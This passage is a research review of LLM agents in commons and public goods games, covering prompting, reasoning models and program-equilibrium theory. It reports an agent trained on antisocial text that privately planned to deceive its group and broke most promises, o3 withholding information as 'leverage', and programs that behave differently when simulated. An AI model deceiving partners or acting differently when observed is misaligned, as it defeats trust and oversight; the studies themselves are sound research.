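Removing the discussion raised overuse of the resource by 22% among the four models with average survival above 10%. In the games with discussion, more than half of the messages were negotiation, and agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Agents used only about 1% of messages to punish someone or make excuses. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the agents a shared limit.

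### Does universalization improve cooperation or arithmetic?

Universalization is the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?" Piatti and colleagues tried to prompt this reasoning by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. For the fishery, they wrote that if everyone fished more than a given number of tons, the fish population would shrink the next month. The program calculated the number, which is 10 when the lake is full.

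With this sentence, on average, groups survived four months longer and each agent caught 29 tons more. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku went from never reaching month twelve to always reaching it.

The sentence combines a moral idea with the answer to a calculation, and several results suggest that the calculation did most of the work. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per setting and added newer models. Their results for months survived and average tons per agent, where the maximum sustainable total is 120, include:

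| Model | Months, standard prompt | Months, with added sentence | Tons, standard prompt | Tons, with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119.4 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
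| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 32.7 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o already sustained the lake, but it caught far less than it safely could. The extra sentence made it fish more, which an appeal to restraint wouldn't do but knowing the threshold would. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o-mini's agents ended up with 20 tons each, an equal split of the whole lake. When told the threshold, they split the sustainable catch equally instead. They seem to have wanted a fair division both times but to have divided the wrong quantity the first time.

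Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, separated the effect of the number from that of the principle more directly by comparing several kinds of moral and social reasoning prompts. They found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones, and they attribute most of the universalization gain to the numbers. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that explicit limits greatly helped older models, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

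Newer models can also work out the limit for themselves. *Theory of Scene* (2026) introduces a prompting method in which agents first consider whether their roles overlap and whether they compete for the same resource. In a sample run, all five agents took 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it.

Knowing the sustainable limit isn't always enough, though, because an agent also has to act on it. In the pasture scenario, runs with Llama-3-70B and Mixtral still collapsed almost at once after Piatti and colleagues gave the agents the threshold. The experiments show that many early failures came from miscalculation. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent that knows the limit will respect it when it would gain by slightly exceeding it, because the agents in these tests had no strong reason to cheat.

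### Reproductions and newer models

Curvo and colleagues confirmed which of the original models succeed at the fishery and which fail, but with only three runs. Their extra experiments also showed that the story strongly affects the results. In one, the mathematics stayed the same, but housemates had to remove accumulating trash instead of catching fish. Most models that had failed at fishing succeeded here, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B. Curvo and colleagues suggest that loss aversion explains this. They also note that the agents discussed taking turns, which never happened in the fishery, so familiarity with household chores may explain the result equally well.

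They also tested groups that mixed models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month but cut its catch to a sustainable level after being asked to stop. All three of these groups reached month twelve. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one group in three lasted that long, and with three or four, the fish stock collapsed almost immediately. Persuasion worked on an agent that had misjudged the limit, provided enough fish remained after the first month to continue.

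Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason in steps, could sustain the resource, which contradicts the original claim that only the largest models can. Van Erven et al. found that models with this kind of training did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses an adapted version of the game. In its equal-role baseline, GPT-5 reached month twelve in all five runs with the maximum efficiency of 1.000. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also survived every run, with efficiencies of 0.809 and 0.851. GPT-4o-mini had collapsed in the first month of Curvo and colleagues' standard game, so the adapted version is probably easier, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

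The standard fishery also has an obvious solution, because an equal split of the sustainable catch is enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) removes this solution. Each agent needs 7 tons a month, covers any shortfall from savings, and leaves the game for good when its savings run out. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 tons, so the sustainable catch falls to 28 tons while five agents need 35. Unless the agents have resources from outside the lake, they must reduce what they need or lose a member.

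### Describing the relations between agents

Changing how agents see one another can affect the outcome even if the rules stay the same. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of the group's relationships to each agent's prompt. Depending on the condition, these covered how favourably two agents regarded each other, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, running each setting five times.

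They combined survival, catches, inequality and overuse into a single score. Groups of three with entirely positive relations scored clearly higher than those with entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relation type. The results for the other two combinations, both with Qwen, were uncertain.

Hostile descriptions may do harm, so this comparison doesn't show that friendly ones help. Compared with a prompt that described no relations, friendly descriptions made little difference to GPT-4.1 in groups of five. They helped Llama in several settings, and sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the other two models. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral changed the results. A designer who wants a group to manage a resource well has more reason to remove hostile descriptions than to add friendly ones.

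### One agent with antisocial training

The agents in most of these experiments overfished openly. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied an agent that concealed its intentions. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, about why people use AI chatbots. Most users in the antisocial version of the documents wanted to exploit others, while those in the prosocial version wanted to help. Both versions covered the same tasks and settings, and neither included instructions for how the model should behave.

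Kumar and colleagues then put the trained models into the fishery, where every agent had the goal of maximising its own long-term income:

| Group | Reached month 12 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

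The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes from that month included a plan to mislead the group. After promising a limit, it broke the promise in 82% of the following months. This is close to the 84% that Tirapongprasert and colleagues found in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although their agents' prompt included permission to mislead and this agent's did not.

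In one run, an antisocial agent called Luke took 30 tons in month one while the others took 10 each, as in the example above. When they objected, Luke promised to take 10 next time but privately planned to take 12, because such a small excess could be "easily explained away". It then told the others that it had been making up for being too cautious in earlier months, although its only earlier catch was the 30 tons. It planned to take another 12 in month three, again with an excuse ready. In month four it took 15 of the last 30 tons, and the lake collapsed.

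An excess of two tons sounds harmless, but the shortfall grows as the fish reproduce. Suppose the lake starts full, four agents always take 10, and one always takes 12:

| Month | Stock | Total catch | Tons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 96 | 52 | 44 |
| 3 | 88 | 52 | 36 |
| 4 | 72 | 52 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The others can prevent this by cutting their own catches, but doing so rewards the agent that cheats. They must have done so in Luke's run, because four catches of 10 tons in month two would have left too few fish for the lake to hold 30 tons in month four.

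Luke misled the other agents for a while, but the deception didn't serve its stated goal either. Its catches of 30, 12, 12 and 15 tons total 69, far below the 120 it could have caught by taking 10 a month for a year.

The single prosocial agent is a useful control because it went through the same training and hardly disturbed the group. Training on text about misbehaving AI systems had a weaker effect. Of 15 groups with one such agent, 5 survived, and that agent rarely planned to deceive. However, groups of five prosocial agents did worse than groups of five original ones, so the training may have damaged the models' ability to play. Kumar and colleagues report that it lowered some benchmark scores and caused formatting errors. A further round of training reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. They found a similar trend with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, but the lake already collapsed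 in half of the games played by its original version.

Piatti and colleagues had tried something similar in 2024 by adding a newcomer to a group of four agents in month four. In its prompt, they told the newcomer that it only wanted to make money and didn't care whether the lake had fish in the future. All five fishery groups still reached month twelve, and in one example the others talked the newcomer into smaller catches. None of the pasture groups survived. The four original agents had already settled on a limit when the newcomer arrived, and they had been told in their prompt that they cared about their village. The two experiments therefore don't show whether Kumar and colleagues' agent was harder to persuade or just arrived earlier.

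### Agents that value the group's catch

If talk can't stop a determined cheat, the group could adopt enforceable rules, or its members could care about the total catch. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that rules alone will often fall short. They model a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff, with λ = 0 for a selfish agent. In the earlier example, catching an extra ton raised the agent's own payoff by 0.6 tons and lowered the group's total by 1 ton, so an agent with λ above 0.6 would leave that ton in the lake.

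Their theorem concerns contracts that can't distinguish between all the situations that matter. Suppose the fish sometimes double and sometimes grow by only half, and a contract can't refer to the growth rate. From a full lake, the sustainable catch is 50 tons in the first case and about 33 in the second, so any fixed limit is wrong in at least one of them. Huang and colleagues assume that, under every available contract, there is some chance of a situation in which the best joint outcome is not a Nash equilibrium for selfish players. They prove that every such contract then leaves an expected loss, and that the best outcome becomes an equilibrium if λ is large enough.

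The proof rests mainly on the assumption that selfish players can't sustain the best outcome in some situations, which implies that they lose something on average. The assumption fails if a contract can observe everything relevant, or can attach large enough rewards to the right outcome. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often real contracts are this limited, which the theorem doesn't establish. Even for prosocial agents, the best outcome may be only one of several equilibria.

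Huang and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma-4-31B. One test was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player also chose how much effort to make, and contracts could not observe the effort. The table gives average efficiency, where 100% means that the players always reached the best joint outcome:

| Contract | Told to be selfish | No added goal | Told to be prosocial |
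|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written agreement, not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Agreement enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Agents with a selfish goal exploited the gap in the contract, cooperating where their actions could be observed and saving effort elsewhere. Models without an added goal (middle column) came fairly close to the best outcome once they had any agreement, which weakens the conclusion that contracts need prosocial agents. The right-hand column mainly shows that the models follow an instruction to maximise the group's payoff.

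In a fishery with contracts, moving from the least to the most prosocial setting lengthened survival by about four months on average and raised the total catch by about 120 units. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by only about 30 units. Enforced agreements reduced it when the growth rate was fixed, because agents set limits far below what the lake could sustain and seldom revised them. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, but the program stopped them.

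One selfish agent in a prosocial group can still collapse the resource and earn more than the others while the resource lasts. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code for a prosocial goal before agreeing to work together. That would help only if the code reveals how the agent will act. Luke, for example, had the same goal in its prompt as the other agents but differed in its training.

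## Public goods games and the effect of reasoning

In the fishery, many groups failed because agents miscalculated, so better reasoning should help them. But in a single-round public goods game, an agent that calculates correctly finds that every contribution lowers its own score. Two studies from 2025 concluded that models that reason more cooperate less. Both compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

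### Single-round games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each model that it was in a group of four and had 100 points to keep or contribute. The program doubled all contributions and split them equally among the four. A model that contributes gets back only 50 points from its own contribution, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

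They ran every setting 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. They then compared models from four companies with their reasoning counterparts, and also ran a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how often each model cooperated:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
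|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

Cooperation fell in every pair in the table, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison, which shows a small drop, best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off. The other pairs are separately released models that may differ in more than reasoning.

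The test with GPT-4o also used a single model and found a large drop. However, GPT-4o generated the reasoning steps itself, and they were not neutral. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had given the model no goal.

Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. These figures appear to be how much more each group earned in total than if its agents had kept everything. The maximum gain is 4,000, because each of the four agents can contribute ten times and each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, whose cooperation declined over the rounds. But o1 also began to cooperate more when it played with GPT-4o.

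### Paying to punish or reward

People often sustain cooperation in these games by paying to punish free-riders. Li and Shirado tested whether models punish in single-round games where a model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from another player. With no later rounds, the punisher gets nothing in return, so a model that maximized only its own points would never punish. When the other player had taken points from a third party, GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59%. When the model itself had given points and received nothing back, the rates were 13% and 4%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in both games, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 on behalf of a third party.

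*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a repeated game, in which punishment could bring later benefits. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one group, members could also spend tokens on each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away. The agents could not talk, and the program reshuffled their labels every round.

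| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
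| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Most settings had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had one each. The reasoning models all contributed less than the other models. Contributions by o1-mini fell towards zero over the game, while o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about half of its tokens.

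All the models gave more rewards than punishments. In the human experiment the game is based on, people gave 1.66 punishments per reward and contributed 18.3 tokens. The models without reasoning had no free-riders to punish, so their results are little evidence of whether they would enforce cooperation. Agents running o1-mini had many free-riders among them but joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time.

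Punishment also lowered average payoffs. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, so o3-mini at high effort would have averaged 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5 tokens. It averaged 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

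### Does reasoning itself lower cooperation?

The average contribution of o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, which is evidence against a simple link between reasoning and free-riding. Affonso also compared three pairs of models with and without reasoning, in games that included the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that the effect on cooperation differed between companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3. Li and Shirado had found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3 in single-round games, where players can't be rewarded later for cooperating.

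Reasoning models also seem to distinguish better between partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionate ones, which try to take more than their share of the gains. In a control game where cooperation was also the best choice for the individual, these models always cooperated, but older models without reasoning did not always do so. *SODE* (2026) reports a similar contrast among smaller models, although one reasoning model, Olmo, barely distinguished between the two types of partner. Llama, which had no reasoning training, tended to cooperate more with extortionate partners.

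The goal matters too. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write complete strategies and turn them into code. Half of the prompts used words such as "altruistic" or "collective", and half used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". The models used low reasoning effort throughout. In the public goods game, their strategies cooperated at these rates, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves in a short game:

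| Model | Collective prompt | Selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the models what to maximise, so the models had to assume a goal. In a sample rationale, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama also mentioned its own payoff, but argued that contributing would raise it by raising the project's earnings. That argument is wrong, because in a group of seven each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Llama also cited possible rewards from the others, which could have made up the difference. Some of the cooperation that disappears with reasoning may therefore have come from a mistake about payoffs.

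The evidence best fits the idea that reasoning helps a model act on the payoffs, given the goal it has been told or has assumed. Cooperation then falls when the goal is the model's own points and cooperating doesn't earn it more of them, but it can rise when partners reciprocate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), for example, more reasoning moved Gemini towards cooperation or defection, whichever the payoff calculation favoured. Tewolde and colleagues, who told agents to maximise their own points, found that recent models defect in single-round games with or without reasoning.

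A direct test would switch reasoning on and off in one model and independently vary whether the model is told to maximise its own points or the group's. Neither of the two 2025 studies did this, so they can't show how much of the drop came from reasoning and how much from the goal the models assumed.

Reasoning can also hurt coordination in ways unrelated to selfishness. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to coordinate without agreeing on a convention beforehand. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini did worse with more reasoning effort because they more often invented a convention and assumed their partner would follow it.

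### Thresholds and the size of the risk

Some public goods pay nothing until the group has invested enough. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested two small models in a game of this kind. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers treat as the stronger reasoner, gradually began to free-ride and stalled before the project paid anything, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

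Messages that committed an agent to a specific number of tokens made cooperation higher and more stable, while vague slogans helped only a little. Unlike an appeal to work together, a promise of ten tokens can be checked against what the sender gives.

The collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues also has a threshold: the six players must contribute 120 of their 240 units to rule out a catastrophe. If the other five each contribute their fair share of 20, a player who does the same keeps 20 units for certain, while one who contributes nothing keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. Contributing therefore does at least as well on average when 20 ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or when the risk is at least 50%. Below 50%, the group does better on average if nobody contributes.

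Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero. By comparison, human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk even though they usually gave the right answer at both levels when the researchers asked in separate requests which strategy would earn more. GPT-5.6 Luna did adjust when the prompt said that only its own payoff mattered, contributing 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

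The agents responded much more to each other than to risk. When their partners always contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. Risk explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for an agent that always chose the best reply. Not all of these responses were sensible. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners gave nothing, even though the group then could not reach the target.

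One unreliable member could also make a group miss its target if the others contributed only what was needed. When a fair share from everyone in the last round would have been just enough to reach the target, Qwen gave nothing 92% of the time. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude agents could still reach it with a Qwen agent in the group because they usually contributed slightly more than they needed to.

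### Larger groups and selection

Willis and colleagues used their coded strategies to study groups of up to 256 players, far more than in the other experiments. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round and couldn't communicate. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and the attitude, collective or selfish, of users whose agents earned more. The table shows where these simulations ended after 2,000 steps, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%):

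| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In this public goods game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four, but only 2/64 (about 3%) in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn enough for other users to copy them, but this rarely happens in a group of 64.

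Huynh and colleagues found that the number of agents being compared also affects which model selection favours. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than the others in its group. At a 90% risk, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini's fair-share play at moderate and high risk. Within one group, whoever contributes less always earns more unless everyone loses everything, but in a larger population, members of groups that reach the target can also earn more than members of groups that miss it.

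### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. An agent that sent a piece still had it afterwards, so unlike a free-rider, who keeps something by not contributing, it served neither its own payoff nor its instructions by withholding help.

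To find out why groups fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program requested every missing piece, and the agents only had to reply and submit their tasks. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a share of what a simple cooperative program achieved, for six of the eight models:

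| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when a program answered all its requests, so it mostly failed at the task itself. The model o3 did well once it no longer had to decide whether to share, which suggests that it had been withholding information. Its private notes also suggest this, since 39.3% of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

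The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play it answered 94.6% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks, but it completed far fewer tasks when a program sent the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have caused part of that drop.

A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Telling o3 to send whatever others requested raised its output by 83%. o3 seems to have treated free sharing as a trade, and the bonus made sharing worthwhile even as a trade. Reasoning alone doesn't explain this mistake, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and did best.

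### Broken promises

An agent can also contribute little without misleading anyone. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, told agents to maximise their own earnings in a 20-round public goods game. Five copies of a model received 20 tokens each per round, and contributions grew by 60%. Some versions of the game had a manager who could punish and reward, but the average contributions below come from games without one:

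| Model | No messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 |

The exact numbers are unreliable. In a separate baseline with the same rules and no messages, Gemini contributed 12.0 tokens instead of 5.6, and Grok contributed 1.5 instead of 0.4.

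Seyedin and colleagues report that Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, or about 19. Grok's deception rate was 0.9%. They present these figures with the baseline results, but agents couldn't send messages in the baseline, and according to a figure caption, the rates cover all the experiments. In the games with public messages and no manager, Qwen's rate was 33.5%.

A promise counted as broken if the contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. The prompt asked for the message and the contribution in the same reply, so an agent couldn't have changed its mind after reading the others' messages. A mismatch could still come from carelessness rather than an intention to mislead.

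Defection and deception need separate measures because one can fall while the other rises. Public messages raised Qwen's contributions from nothing to about five tokens, but they also gave it the chance to make false promises, which a measure of contributions alone would miss. Counting only broken promises would make a silent Grok look like a good partner, although it gave almost nothing. Other players can plan around an agent that openly contributes nothing, but if they believe a false promise, they may contribute to a project they would otherwise have avoided.

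## Programs that read each other: the theory

In the public goods games with messages, an agent had to decide whether to trust a promise without knowing what the sender would do. In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program that can inspect the other program's source code before choosing a move. This can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which is impossible in the ordinary version of the game.

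### Choosing a program instead of a move

In the ordinary single-round game, with the payoffs used so far (3, 2, 1 and 0), switching to defection always gains a player one point, because the other player's move stays the same. In the open-source version, switching to a different program may also change what the other program does, and the player can lose more from that change than they gain by defecting.

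Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004 for a set of programs in which no player can earn more by replacing only its own program. The players are as selfish as in the original game, and the payoffs are the same. Two programs that ignore each other's code and always defect are still an equilibrium, so visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Cooperating only with a copy

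The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 points each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by deviating. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces this idea to papers from 1984 and 1988.

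Tennenholtz showed that comparing code can support many other outcomes. Suppose the players agree that A's program will always cooperate and B's will cooperate 60% of the time, and that each program will defect if the other's code differs from what they agreed. A then earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average, and B earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. This is a program equilibrium, because a player who deviates gets at most 1. As in the repeated game, there are many equilibria, some of them very unequal, and the theory doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

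CliqueBot's weakness is that it responds to how the other program is written rather than what that program does. If two people write CliqueBot independently and one names a variable differently, the two programs defect against each other.

### Cooperating on proof

A better program would cooperate whenever the other program will cooperate with it. But when two such programs meet, each one's move depends on the other's. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with this rule, and that following the dependence back and forth never settles which one happens. If programs A and B each ran the other to find out, A would run B, which would run A again, and so on without end.

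FairBot avoids this by searching for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Arithmetic can express such statements because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as the axioms prove only true statements. An opponent therefore can't earn 3 points. It earns 2 if both cooperate and at most 1 if FairBot defects. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

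It is less obvious that they do cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains how a result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the question. According to the theorem, if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for some particular statement, it can also prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

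1. Take a sentence L with the content "if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that L has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so the fact that L has a proof is itself provable. Combining this fact with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each FairBot finds it and cooperates. This follows directly from their code.
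4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly the content of L, so we have now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, steps 2 and 3 apply without any supposition. There is a proof that both programs cooperate, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

Each program only checks candidate proofs, one of which is valid. Neither program runs the other, so they don't get stuck in a loop.

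The original FairBot can search forever when no proof exists. A practical version needs a limit, so DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") considers only proofs of at most *k* symbols. If *k* is too small, DupocBot defects even against a copy of itself. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough, but their proof doesn't give the threshold. Levine lists finding it as an open problem.

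Searching through every possible proof up to a useful length would also take far too long. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

DupocBot can even defect against a program that cooperates with it. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, again of at most *k* symbols, that the opponent defects. How these two programs play each other had been an open problem since 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches must therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate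 with a defector, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and earns 3 points, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0.

### Running the opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for programs to simulate each other without looping forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it passes its own code to the opponent's program, runs that program, and copies the result.

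When two copies, A and B, meet, A may run B, which may run A again, and so on. But each run cooperates immediately with probability ε, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.1, a chain contains ten runs on average. Each run copies the action of the run it started, so every run in the chain cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

Now suppose a player submits a program that always defects. It earns 3 points with probability ε, when the simulating program cooperates without looking, and 1 point otherwise:

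3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is no better than the 2 points from cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that cooperates with probability *p* gives up *p* points on average compared with always defecting, but it also raises the other program's chance of cooperating by (1 − ε)*p*, which is worth twice as many points. Its total is

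1 + 2ε − *p* + 2(1 − ε)*p* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*,

which is highest at *p* = 1 if ε is below 1/2.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy what the opponent did "last round". In any Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent gains nothing by defecting as long as 1 − ε, the probability of running another simulation, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). The probability of playing another round, δ, had to reach the same threshold in the repeated game.

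The calculation assumes that a program can't tell whether it is in the real game or a simulation. A program that could tell would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and earn 3 points nearly every time.

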